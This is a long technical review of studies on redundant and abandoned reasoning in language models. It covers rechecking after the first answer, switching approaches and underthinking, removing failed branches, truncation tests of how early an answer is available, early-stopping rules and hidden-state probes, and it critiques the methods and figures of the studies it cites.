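On average, the stopped traces were about as accurate as the first candidates, as expected. The two figures were less close on individual test sets. On OlympiadBench, 72.7% of the first candidates were right, but Qwen3-8B gave the right answer 76.9% of the time when it had to stop there. The small model may have missed some first candidates and let the rechecking continue. Or some first candidates may have had the right value in a form that the checking program rejected, and Qwen3-8B corrected the form in its final answer.

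If the second explanation is right, part of the improvement between first and last answers comes from formatting rather than better reasoning. The other models' gains fit this. Averaged over all eight models, the final answer was about 6 points more accurate than the first candidate on OlympiadBench and 4 points on MATH500, where answers can be fractions or formulas. On the two AIME sets, where every answer is a whole number, the gains were 0.6 and 2.1 points.

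The stopped traces scored 3.8 points lower than the first candidates on AIME 2024 and 2.9 points lower on AIME 2025. The small model probably stopped some of these traces before they had reached a real answer, so the trial may overstate how much stopping reduces accuracy on hard problems.

### Shallow checks and an attempt to deepen them

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study that labelled 277,534 of R1's steps, examined the checks made after the first answer. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning, which makes them likely to repeat its mistakes too.

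The researchers then tested whether a more thorough check would do better. They took 62 traces in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong first answer, and cut each one off right after that answer. They used instructions and examples to prompt the model to work out why the attempt had failed, consider what it could have done differently, and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

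This suggests that the models could often have solved the problem but did not use their checks to look for the cause of the error. However, the researchers chose only traces with wrong first answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would lead a model to abandon a right one. They also report no comparison in which the model tries again from the same point without the prompt, so some of the 43 repairs might have happened anyway. Chen, Wu and colleagues add that they did not separate the effects of the different kinds of reflection.

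Rechecks may be more useful when they bring in new information. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten AI agents that work by entering commands on a computer, which lets them run and test what they have made. They checked a complete candidate solution in 99.53% of cases. When a check exposed an error, it was correct 92.65% of the time, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors that checks correctly exposed. Many other errors went unnoticed, but the work after the first complete candidate still contributed substantially to the agents' success. (The 49% is not comparable with the 11% in *REIN*, because it leaves out errors that no check found.)

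### Whether later solutions do harm

Rechecks that change nothing waste tokens, but Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) claim in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") that the first solution is usually the best and that later ones can also mislead the model. They link each error in a trace to the earlier error that caused it, forming branching trees. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained an average of 6.9 such trees, and its later solutions contained 8.1.

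They also count changes between the first solution and the later ones. Excluding cases that were right both times, 13.0% to 21.2% went from right to wrong across five models and two test sets, and only 0.9% to 7.1% went from wrong to right. Because of that exclusion, these percentages don't give the chance that a right first answer later becomes wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 traces, 80 are right throughout, 4 go from right to wrong, 15 stay wrong and 1 goes from wrong to right. Without the 80, the share that went from right to wrong is 4 out of 20, or 20%. But only 4 of the 84 right first answers became wrong, or about 5%.

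Even so, the counts imply that later solutions lower accuracy overall, which conflicts with Kang and colleagues' result. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, Jiang and colleagues list nearly three times as many answers that changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, while Kang and colleagues measured a rise in accuracy from 67.9% to 70.8%. A token limit might explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues limited responses to 16,000 tokens in their main experiments, but the same model averaged 22,998 tokens on this test in Kang and colleagues' trial. If the limit also applied to the counts, some traces may have found the right answer but reached the limit before giving it.

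Jiang and colleagues' own experiments also provide evidence against serious harm from later solutions. Their method for shortening traces steers the model away from likely errors in the first solution and discards later solutions. When they used only the discarding step, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points across seven models and five test sets. If later solutions often spoiled right answers, discarding them should have raised accuracy noticeably, so the result fits better with later solutions being mostly unnecessary.

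Discarding later solutions did not lower the score here, but stopping at the first candidate lowered it by 3.8 points in Kang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different stopping rules. Every two steps, Jiang and colleagues interrupted the model and asked for its answer with four different prompts, 12 times each. They ended the trace only if at least 60% of the replies to each prompt agreed and all four prompts led to the same answer, so the model could keep working while its answers still varied.

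Jiang and colleagues also tested how robust first and later solutions are. They took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B, cut them off at points from 10% to 80% of the way through, and had the model write the rest 100 times. The new endings gave a wrong answer 0.69% of the time for first solutions and 18.2% of the time for later ones. However, the two groups cover different problems, because not every trace has several solutions. The later group could also include correct solutions that followed a wrong first one, and in those cases the model was continuing from text that already contained a wrong answer.

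In the other experiment, inserted prompts pointed out an error. During the first solution, the model made a real correction 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it usually changed the wording but kept the faulty logic (64.2%) or did not correct the error at all (31.1%). Later checks may therefore be less effective even when the model is told about an error.

### Checks before the first answer

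A before-and-after comparison starts at the first candidate answer, so it can't measure the checks that helped produce that answer. Suppose a model is finding the remainder when 7^10 is divided by 5. It replaces 7 with 2 and writes that 2^4 leaves a remainder of 2, then notices that 16 leaves 1, corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer, 4. The comparison would count the first answer as correct but miss the check that made it correct.

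*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 responses as networks that show which earlier steps each step uses, checks or contradicts. It counted 19.1 checks of intermediate steps per trace, against 6.1 checks of the final answer. Where the model explicitly corrected a step, the replacement was more likely than the original to be logically correct and to be used in deriving the correct final answer. Google's Gemini models drew the networks and judged the steps, and they were less reliable at identifying links between steps than at classifying the steps.

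The comparison of originals and replacements leaves out the checks that corrected nothing. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined all the checks of intermediate results that four open models made on four mathematics sets. GPT-5 classified about 85% to 95% of these checks as confirming the existing result. So most checks before the first answer also correct nothing, although the few that correct a step tend to improve it. Steps in which the model reflected on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the trace, and their share was highest on MATH500, the easiest set.

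Long and colleagues tried to remove only the checks that were unlikely to help. Their system detects when a model starts a check and looks up similar checks from the same model's earlier traces. If those rarely found an error, the system inserts a short instruction to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy. Many of the checks were therefore unnecessary, but the result doesn't show that a model could do without all of them.

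In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million reasoning traces for points where the model changed its strategy. Such changes were rare and seldom improved accuracy.

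## Counting changes of approach: switching and underthinking

Thought switches usually come earlier in a trace than rechecks. If the model drops an approach that was a dead end, the tokens it used there went toward finding that out. But if the approach would have worked, the wasted tokens are the ones after the switch. Dropping a workable approach in this way is called underthinking, and Wang and colleagues tried to measure it in January 2025.

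To find the switches, researchers read responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and collected the expressions that tend to open a new approach. Llama 3.3 then searched each response for such expressions and classified each one as a real change or a habit of style. A "thought" is the text between two real changes, and it can run to hundreds of tokens.

On the 2024 AIME, wrong answers from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 contained on average 3.25 times as many tokens as right ones and 5.18 times as many switches of approach. Longer responses have more room for switches, but length explains only part of the gap, since the wrong answers also had about 1.6 times as many switches per token (5.18 / 3.25). In two models without reasoning training, right and wrong answers were about equally long.

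A model may switch approaches often because it abandons good ones, or because it doesn't understand the problem and has no good approach to abandon. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues gave two models distilled from R1 each thought from the wrong responses, along with the problem and the correct answer. The models judged whether the thought could lead to that answer and rated their confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one model gave it a 2. By this standard, over 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one correct thought, often among the first few.

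### The underthinking score

For the N wrong responses on a test, the underthinking score is

ξ_UT = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂_i / T_i)

T_i is the number of tokens in response i, and T̂_i is the number up to the end of the first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, T̂_i equals T_i and the response scores 0, because the model had none to abandon.

One of QwQ's responses has 25 thoughts. The problem gives two equations that resemble ellipses, one centered at (0, 0) and the other at (20, 11). QwQ states this in its first thought, which ends at token 411 and could have led to the answer. It then tries other approaches for the remaining 7,270 tokens and finishes with a guess. The response's underthinking score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

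Average scores ranged from 37.0% for R1 on the 2024 AIME to 75.7% for an earlier preview version of R1 on the same test. Some of these averages are based on very few responses. R1 solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems, which leaves eight wrong answers to score.

### Whether the abandoned thoughts were correct

Wang and colleagues tested their judges on the final thoughts of 90 QwQ responses to AIME problems. The judges correctly labeled 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones.

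That error rate matters because a response contains many thoughts, and the judges need to accept only one for the response to count as containing a correct thought. Suppose a response consists of ten wrong thoughts and the judges' errors are independent. The chance that they reject all ten is 0.818^10, or about 13%, so they would accept at least one about 87% of the time. Even with no correct thoughts, such responses would have an average underthinking score of about 0.52 if the ten thoughts were equally long, which is well within the range that Wang and colleagues reported.

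The judges' errors are probably not independent, since judges that misunderstand one problem may pass several bad thoughts on it and none on the next. If every error were repeated across all ten thoughts, the judges would wrongly mark a thought correct in only 18% of such responses. The true figure probably lies between 18% and 87%, a range too wide to show how many of the abandoned thoughts were good.

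The test may make the judges look better than they were, for two reasons. A final thought usually ends in an answer that a judge can compare with the correct one, whereas an early thought may stop halfway. Also, a thought that only sets up the equations contains few steps that could be wrong, and judges who know the answer may see how to finish it even if the model that wrote it could not.

Difficulty could also cause both the switching and the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts rises with the difficulty level of MATH500 problems, and *SmartSwitch* found the same for very short thoughts, those under 100 tokens each. If wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, they will contain more switches even if switching does no harm.

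### Testing abandoned branches by computation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, replaced the judges with a program. They gave Qwen3-8B three kinds of puzzle in which a program can work out whether a correct solution is still reachable from a given point: logic grids, the 24 Game (combining numbers to make 24) and planning tasks. A language model translated each step of a trace into a standard form, and the program arranged the results and hypotheses in a tree. Whenever Qwen3-8B left a branch, the program tested whether that branch could still have succeeded.

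Half of the steps flagged as underthinking because of switching words had left a branch that was already unworkable. When Qwen3-8B abandoned a workable hypothesis, it returned to it in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the puzzle. Traces with such an abandonment were about as likely to end in a wrong answer as other traces of the same length on the same task (odds ratio 1.07). For traces containing a derivation that the earlier results did not permit, the odds ratio was 2.90. Abandoning a workable hypothesis mainly made the trace longer, with the detour typically taking up about 21% of it.

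Li and colleagues compared traces of equal length, which may have hidden some of the harm. A detour makes a trace longer, and a longer trace is more likely to run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Their measure of "workable" is also generous, because a solution can be reachable in principle even when the model has no prospect of finding it. Four human reviewers, who could see the record of the abandoned branch, confirmed only 32% of the underthinking cases that the program flagged and 27% of those flagged by switching words.

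Departures from a complete, correct solution looked more serious. Between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained such a solution, which Qwen3-8B left to search elsewhere or check again. Most of these traces then gave a wrong answer or hit the token limit. But most departures of this kind occurred in traces that ended correctly, so leaving a finished solution was usually unnecessary but did not make the final answer wrong.

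### Penalizing the words that open a switch

If leaving good approaches causes wrong answers, a model that switches less should make fewer of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with a penalty on words such as "alternatively". Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty changes the logit z of a switching word to

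ẑ = z − α, for the first β tokens of each thought

They set α to 3 and β to 600. Subtracting 3 divides the odds of a word by about 20, so a word with a 50% chance of coming next falls to about 5%. After 600 tokens the penalty ends and the model can switch approaches freely, whereas a method that bans "wait" does so for the whole trace.

They chose these settings from QwQ's results on the 2022 and 2023 AIME. Accuracy did not vary smoothly with the settings. At a strength of 3, it was 39.8% with a duration of 600, the best result, but 37.1% with a duration of 700. They then tested the penalty with 32 attempts per problem.

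| Model and test set | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hardest MATH500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose in every row, but not in proportion to the fall in switching. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came with the smallest reduction in switching words. R1 cut its switching words by more than half and gained 1 point. R1 had less room to improve, which could explain its small gain, but not why QwQ gained only 1.5 points on the science questions while using a third as many switching words. Simply asking R1 to complete every idea before moving on lowered its accuracy slightly, to 72.4%.

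The penalty had less effect when *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later applied it to four other models. Averaged over four test sets, accuracy rose by 0.05 to 1.75 points and token use barely changed. On the 2024 AIME, three of the models improved, but Qwen3-8B fell from 62.1% to 58.3%.

### Discouraging only some switches

Penalizing every early switch also keeps the model on approaches it should drop. Two other methods try to suppress only switches away from promising approaches.

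*SmartSwitch* uses a process reward model, which is trained to score steps of reasoning. When a word such as "alternatively" appears, this model scores the thought that the main model has just left. If the score is above 0.7, the system removes the switch and inserts a prompt at the end of the old thought to explore it further. It does this at most three times per problem. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose by 4.1 to 11.2 points in five models. Intervening at every switch, with the same limit of three, lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 20.0% to 18.9%, which suggests that the choice of switches matters.

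However, these gains depend on the exact threshold. At 0.69 or 0.71, three of the five models did worse on the 2024 AIME than with no intervention, and the other two gained about a point or less. Such a small change in the threshold should affect few interventions, which suggests that much of the improvement at 0.70 is due to chance. The paper describes its results as averages over 32 attempts per problem, but all ten AIME scores with the intervention correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. Averages would rarely all be whole numbers, so the scores may come from single runs, in which solving three more problems raises the score by 10 points.

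Peng and colleagues changed the model itself through training. They split each response into thoughts wherever a step opened with a phrase such as "another way", or wherever the model was very uncertain about the next token on both sides of a paragraph break. They then gave the model the question and one of its own thoughts, and had it continue to an answer while they suppressed words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the answer was right, they counted the thought as promising and trained the model to prefer this direct completion to what it had originally written next. If the answer was wrong, they left the switch away from that thought out of the training data.

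On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 6.7 points in the four models. Average token use over the four test sets fell by 19% to 35%. To test whether the models could still leave a bad approach, Peng and colleagues collected responses whose first thought was wrong and had the models continue from there. A 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 20.3% of cases after training, up from 13.2% before, and Qwen3-8B in 26.6%, up from 23.5%. The models therefore seem to have kept their ability to change approach when the first one is wrong.

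It is less clear that the training cured underthinking. A model that can see the question can ignore the thought it was given and solve the problem from scratch, so a right answer doesn't prove that the thought was promising. Responses were also limited to 14,336 tokens, and some of the gain may come from finishing within that limit. In the paper's example, Qwen3-8B must find three coefficients of a polynomial. Before training, it reaches the limit after 11 thoughts without giving a final answer. But its second and third thoughts check values it has already found, and it is already testing the correct triple, (6, 31, −1), in the tenth. This looks more like overthinking than underthinking. After training, it answers correctly in 7,413 tokens.

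### The failed-step fraction

Comparing several attempts at the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for ten reasoning models, including R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. Each model answered 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, with 16 attempts per question.

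Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, turned every trace into a graph. Each distinct step became a node, with an arrow from one step to another if the second used information from the first. A new attempt branches off from the step it builds on, not from the abandoned attempt before it. Claude colored successful steps blue and failed attempts pink, and the failed-step fraction is the share of nodes that are pink. An attempt counts as failed if the model gave it up, so a trace can reach a wrong answer without any failed nodes.

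Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average failed-step fraction and average correctness from the values for each trace, then correlated the differences. Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right in all ten models and on both sets of questions. Shorter traces and traces with less checking also tended to be right more often, but less consistently. In Claude's mathematics traces, more checking went with higher accuracy.

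Feng and colleagues also had each model answer the 2025 AIME problems 64 times and picked the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction. This improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. They treat the result as evidence that failed steps cause wrong answers, but the method would work equally well if failed steps were only a symptom, because an attempt that starts with a good idea will have both few failed steps and a right answer.

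### Cutting failed branches out

Feng and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence of cause. They took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, located a failed branch in each, and discarded everything after it. For each trace, the model then wrote eight new endings with the branch left in, eight with it cut out, and eight with a short summary in its place. This lets the model rewrite everything that follows the branch, unlike deleting a single step from a finished trace.

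| Model and branch | Right with the branch | Right without it | Right with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Cutting the branch out raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, even though the model had already given up that approach. This is probably because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. After the model writes "alternatively", the failed attempt is still in its context, including any wrong values and assumptions.

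An abandoned approach can cause an error in the final answer even when the new method doesn't need any of the earlier work. For example, a model looking for the remainder of 7^10 on division by 5 might start by multiplying out and write 7^4 = 2407 instead of 2401. Because multiplying out is slow, it switches to powers of 2, which leave the same remainders. When it needs the remainder of 2^4, it may reuse the remainder of 2407, which is 2, instead of the correct value, 1, and so get the final answer wrong.

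The summaries described what had failed but left out the details, and in three of the four rows they kept most of the benefit. In those cases, the detailed working seems to have done more harm than the knowledge that an approach had failed. The exception is the first failed branch in gpt-oss-120b's traces, where the summary helped by only 1.5 points.

All of these traces had ended in wrong answers, so the experiment probably overstates the harm that an average failed branch does. In a successful trace, a failed branch may have ruled out a likely mistake. Feng and colleagues also don't report a comparison that removes an equally long stretch of successful work, so part of the gain could come from the model having less text to process. Even with the failed branch removed, more than 60% of the new endings were wrong.

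### Returning to rejected answers

Because rejected results stay in the trace, the model can also pick them up again. *LONGREASONARENA* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems that require them to carry out an algorithm by hand. In failed traces, QwQ-32B often moved from one wrong answer to another, returned to a result it had rejected, and repeated similar checks without progress. On the easiest level of the benchmark, GPT-5 counted 0.2 of these harmful oscillations per successful trace and 1.03 per failed one, leaving out genuine corrections.

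The counts are per trace, and the failed traces were much longer, so they had more room for oscillation. The counts also don't show whether oscillation caused the failures, since a model that can't find the answer may oscillate because it has nothing better to try.

Ding and colleagues also had QwQ spell words by moving between adjacent letters in a grid. In one reasoning trace, it repeatedly followed the same few paths from the same starting square. At one point it wrote that it would "take a different route" and then repeated an earlier one. On average, QwQ found only 4.9 distinct paths per trace. A penalty on switching would not help much here, because QwQ needed to switch to paths it had not yet tried.

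## Cutting the trace short: when the answer is already available

Marking the candidate answers in a trace shows when a model states an answer, but the model may be able to give that answer earlier. To test this, researchers stop the trace partway and make the model answer immediately. This truncation test has produced some of the highest estimates of redundancy, up to 93% of the steps, but also some much lower ones.

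### How the test works

1. The model writes a complete trace and a final answer.
2. The researchers divide the trace into steps and keep only the first k of them (the *prefix*).
3. They add the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, often followed by the start of an answer, such as "The final answer is".
4. The model completes the answer. This is its *trial answer* for that prefix.
5. The researchers repeat this for other values of k and compare the trial answers with the correct answer, or with the model's own final answer.

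With k = 0 the prefix is empty, and the model has only the question.

Suppose a model gives the following trial answers for the eight-step example, which asks for the remainder when 7^10 is divided by 5. The numbers are invented.

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The model first gives the correct answer, 4, after step 1. If one correct answer is enough, the other seven steps (87.5%) are redundant. But step 1 only restates the question, and a power of 7 can leave only four remainders, so the model may have guessed. After steps 2 and 4 it answers 1, which is the remainder of the last number in the text. Its answer stays at 4 only from step 5 onward, so if the answer must also stay correct, only the last three steps (37.5%) are redundant.

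If a model answers correctly after its reasoning trace is cut short, the prefix was enough for that model to reach the answer. The prefix may not have contained the answer, though, because the model could have worked out the rest while answering.

### Origin in research on faithfulness

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this test "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used it to study whether a model's written reasoning faithfully describes how the model reaches its answer. If the answer is the same however early the text stops, the reasoning may be *post hoc*, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled.

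Their model had 175 billion parameters but no reasoning training, and it wrote four sentences on average when asked to think step by step. They cut the text before the first sentence and after each one. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

Reasoning can change an answer without improving it. LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, ranked second to AQuA in how much the answers depended on the reasoning text, but the reasoning raised accuracy there by only 1 point. Later studies apply the same procedure to traces of thousands of tokens, and many use it to measure how much of the reasoning is unnecessary.

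### The shortest prefix that gives the right answer

Zhai and colleagues call the shortest prefix that leads to a correct answer the *critical prefix*, and count all later steps as redundant. They tested four models on 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem, and kept the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer. They also repeated the test by giving the question and the prefix to GPT-4o-mini, a separate, non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

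| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, hardest level | GSM8K, outside reader | MATH-500, outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 46.1% | 34.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and test set, the median critical prefix was a single step. In one trace, R1 took 86 steps to work out where log x² is defined, though the first step was enough. In another, it took 45 steps to convert a number to a different base and needed all of them.

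These figures may be less precise than they look. Zhai and colleagues report 69.0% for R1 on MATH-500 in their main results, but they got 76.3% with the same rule for merging short steps when they checked whether that rule affected the result.

### The golden step

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) compares trial answers with the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The paper calls the first step at which the two match the *golden step*. In five open models, an average of 41% to 52% of the tokens came after this step, across five test sets (MATH-500, two years of the AIME, OlympiadBench and GPQA Diamond).

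Min and colleagues describe the model as already committed to its answer at the golden step. This claims more than a first match shows, because the model can still switch to a different trial answer and later return to the matching one.

### Repeated trial answers

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), Guan, Li and colleagues had the model answer 16 times at every cut, because a single trial answer may be right by luck. They tested gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 models and three models distilled from R1, using 16 traces per question and cutting each trace about every 256 tokens.

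P(k) is the share of the 16 answers that are right after k steps, and L(k) is the number of tokens in those steps. The reference point k* is the earliest cut at which P(k) reaches its highest value. For a trace with n steps, the two measures are

Overthinking Ratio = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)

Accuracy Degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

For example, suppose a trace is 4,000 tokens long. The model gets 14 of 16 answers right after 1,000 tokens, its highest score, and 12 of 16 at the end. The Overthinking Ratio is 75%, and the Accuracy Degradation is 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points.

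| Test set | Overthinking Ratio | Accuracy Degradation | Right with an empty prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points | 13.1% |
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points | 69.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 17.0 points | 37.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points | 25.8% |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points | 36.3% |

The test set with the most surplus text, MATH500, shows the least loss of accuracy. Late in a trace, most steps leave P(k) unchanged.

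### Why the estimates differ

The shortest prefix that Zhai and colleagues test is one step, so when one step is enough, the model may not have needed the trace at all. On MATH500, 69.1% of the answers that Guan and colleagues collected without any trace were right. For their larger Qwen3 model the share was 59%, and Zhai and colleagues found that one step was enough in more than half of the correct traces from a similar Qwen3 model. The comparison is rough because the two experiments allowed answers of different lengths, but in many of the cases where one step was enough, the model could probably have answered without a trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by recording a trial answer before any reasoning.

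The result is very different when a model can't answer directly. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), only 3.5% of the final correct answers were available after the first step. The paper also supplied a known correct solution one step at a time. Accuracy was 2% with no steps, 53% after three, 77% after four and 99% with the whole solution.

The length of the trial answer also matters, because **a forced answer can itself contain reasoning**. Zhai and colleagues allow 64 tokens and begin the answer for the model, which leaves little room for reasoning. Guan and colleagues allow 4,096 tokens, more than the average MATH500 trace in their study (3,678), and instruct the model to reason step by step on mathematics problems. A model can therefore solve the whole problem after its trace is cut off, using tokens that aren't counted as part of the trace.

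This probably explains why the two studies disagree about R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. Zhai and colleagues found 61% redundancy, and Guan and colleagues found 82%, although requiring the highest success rate is stricter than requiring one right answer. In the second study, the model was right 82% of the time with an empty prefix.

The choice of traces also affects the figures. Zhai and colleagues exclude the 640 traces that ended in a wrong answer. Redundancy falls as problems get harder, and hard problems produce more wrong answers, so excluding these traces probably raises average redundancy. Min and colleagues include wrong traces and use harder test sets, which may explain much of the difference between their 41–52% and the first study's 61–93%.

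Guan and colleagues also include wrong traces. If every trial answer in a trace is wrong, all the cuts tie at zero, and the earliest of them is the empty prefix. The whole trace then counts as overthinking, even though the correct answer was never available.

Accuracy Degradation can also be inflated by chance, because P(k*) is the highest of many noisy measurements. GPQA questions have four options. Suppose a model answers at random 16 times at each of 20 cuts, roughly the usual number of cuts for a GPQA trace, and then settles on a wrong option. On average, 4 of the 16 answers at each cut will be right, but the best of the 20 cuts will average about 7.4, or 46%. The trace then shows a loss of 46 points, although the model never had more than a 25% chance of answering correctly. About 37% of the GPQA traces ended wrong. If all of them behaved like this, chance alone would produce an average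 loss of 17 points, which is the reported figure.

Real traces won't all behave like this, but Guan and colleagues confirmed that the number of answers per cut affects both measures. Using 4 answers instead of 16 raised the average Overthinking Ratio from 64.3% to 74.7% and the Accuracy Degradation from 9.0 to 11.1 points. Both measures were still falling as the number of answers approached 16, so the true values are probably lower than those measured with 16.

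GPT-4o-mini, the outside reader, gives lower figures than the models themselves, especially for Qwen3. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from its own style of text. Qwen3 may also be finishing more of the reasoning itself, since only GPT-4o-mini was told to rely solely on the reasoning provided. GPT-4o-mini's range of 31% to 60% is therefore a closer estimate of the share of steps that come after the answer is already in the text, although it could still solve some easy problems from the question alone.

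A trial answer can also lag behind the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer after each step. In one trace, the model derives that the minimum of an expression is at least 16, but the probability of the answer "16" stays at about 0 until the model writes that the minimum is 16, when it jumps to 1. In another trace, the probability of the right answer is already 0.97 after the first step. The model then correctly calculates the speeds of five runners over ten more steps, which change the probability by at most 0.03.

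### Stopping without hindsight

All three studies find the best stopping point from the finished trace, but a model in use would have to detect it before generating the rest.

Zhai and colleagues tried stopping 450 of R1's MATH-500 traces as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. This cut the average length by 68%, from 1,369 words to 432, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. R1 often repeats an intermediate result before using it, so this rule can stop a trace too early. In the eight-step example, the rule would stop correctly after step 6, because steps 5 and 6 both end in 4. But if the model had followed step 4 with "So 2^4 leaves 1", the rule would have stopped there with the wrong answer, 1.

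Cutting every trace early is risky even with an average redundancy of 90%. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the first half of correct MATH-500 traces, about 75% to 85% of the trial answers were right.

More elaborate rules rely on trial answers that the model is made to give while it is still reasoning. Min and colleagues tested two such rules on finished traces. One stops the reasoning when the model gives its trial answer an average probability above 0.95 per token, and the other when three trial answers in a row agree. The trial answer was wrong at 44% of the confidence stops and 64% of the agreement stops. The model would have reached the right answer if it had continued in 42% of the confidence failures and 55% of the agreement failures. These averages imply that roughly a fifth of all confidence stops and a third of all agreement stops replaced a right final answer with a wrong one.

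Agreement between trial answers is misleading because a model can repeat the same wrong answer several times while still working on the problem. In one comparison, an existing method that stops when consecutive trial answers agree cut Qwen3-30B's token use by 91% but lowered its average accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. By contrast, stopping once the model had stated an answer in the trace lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 3.8 points in the experiment by Kang and colleagues.

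Trial answers also use tokens. On GPQA Diamond, one confidence-based method made an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model write about four times as many tokens as it did without early stopping.

Min and colleagues' own method prompts for a trial answer only when a small language model flags a step as repeating the one before it. It stops the trace if confidence in the answer is high and the answer is the same at the next repetition. A second rule stops long traces that keep repeating without passing this check. Together, the two rules saved 26.2% of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy, compared with the 41% to 52% that came after the golden step. Some of the savings came from traces that would have been wrong anyway. In the three models they examined more closely, these made up 53% to 68% of the traces stopped by the second rule.

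Guan and colleagues calculated how much better a perfect rule for cutting traces short could do. The models could match their full accuracy with a limit of 14.2% of the usual tokens if every trace stopped at its own best cut. They would need 35.0% if all 16 traces for a question shared one token limit, and 71.4% if the only choice for each question was between a full trace and none. Two traces by the same model on the same question differed in their Overthinking Ratio by 20 points on average, so a limit that suits one trace is often wrong for another.

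The 14.2% is probably too optimistic, because Guan and colleagues used the same 16 answers to choose each stopping point and to score it, and didn't count the tokens in the answers. The three existing methods they tested all fell short of these ideal results.

### Reading the answer from hidden states

Some researchers look for a stopping signal inside the model instead of prompting it for an answer. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict something from these numbers.

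Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct. They took traces from QwQ-32B and five models distilled from R1, split them at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and merged the pieces so that each contained one answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each answer right or wrong. The probes received the model's hidden state at the end of each piece and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

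Such a probe can be scored by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for random guessing. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, the probe's score was 80% to 84% on three sets of mathematics problems and 67% on logic puzzles. For the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, it was over 90% on the AIME. The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate, with an average gap from the actual success rate that was usually within about 10 percentage points.

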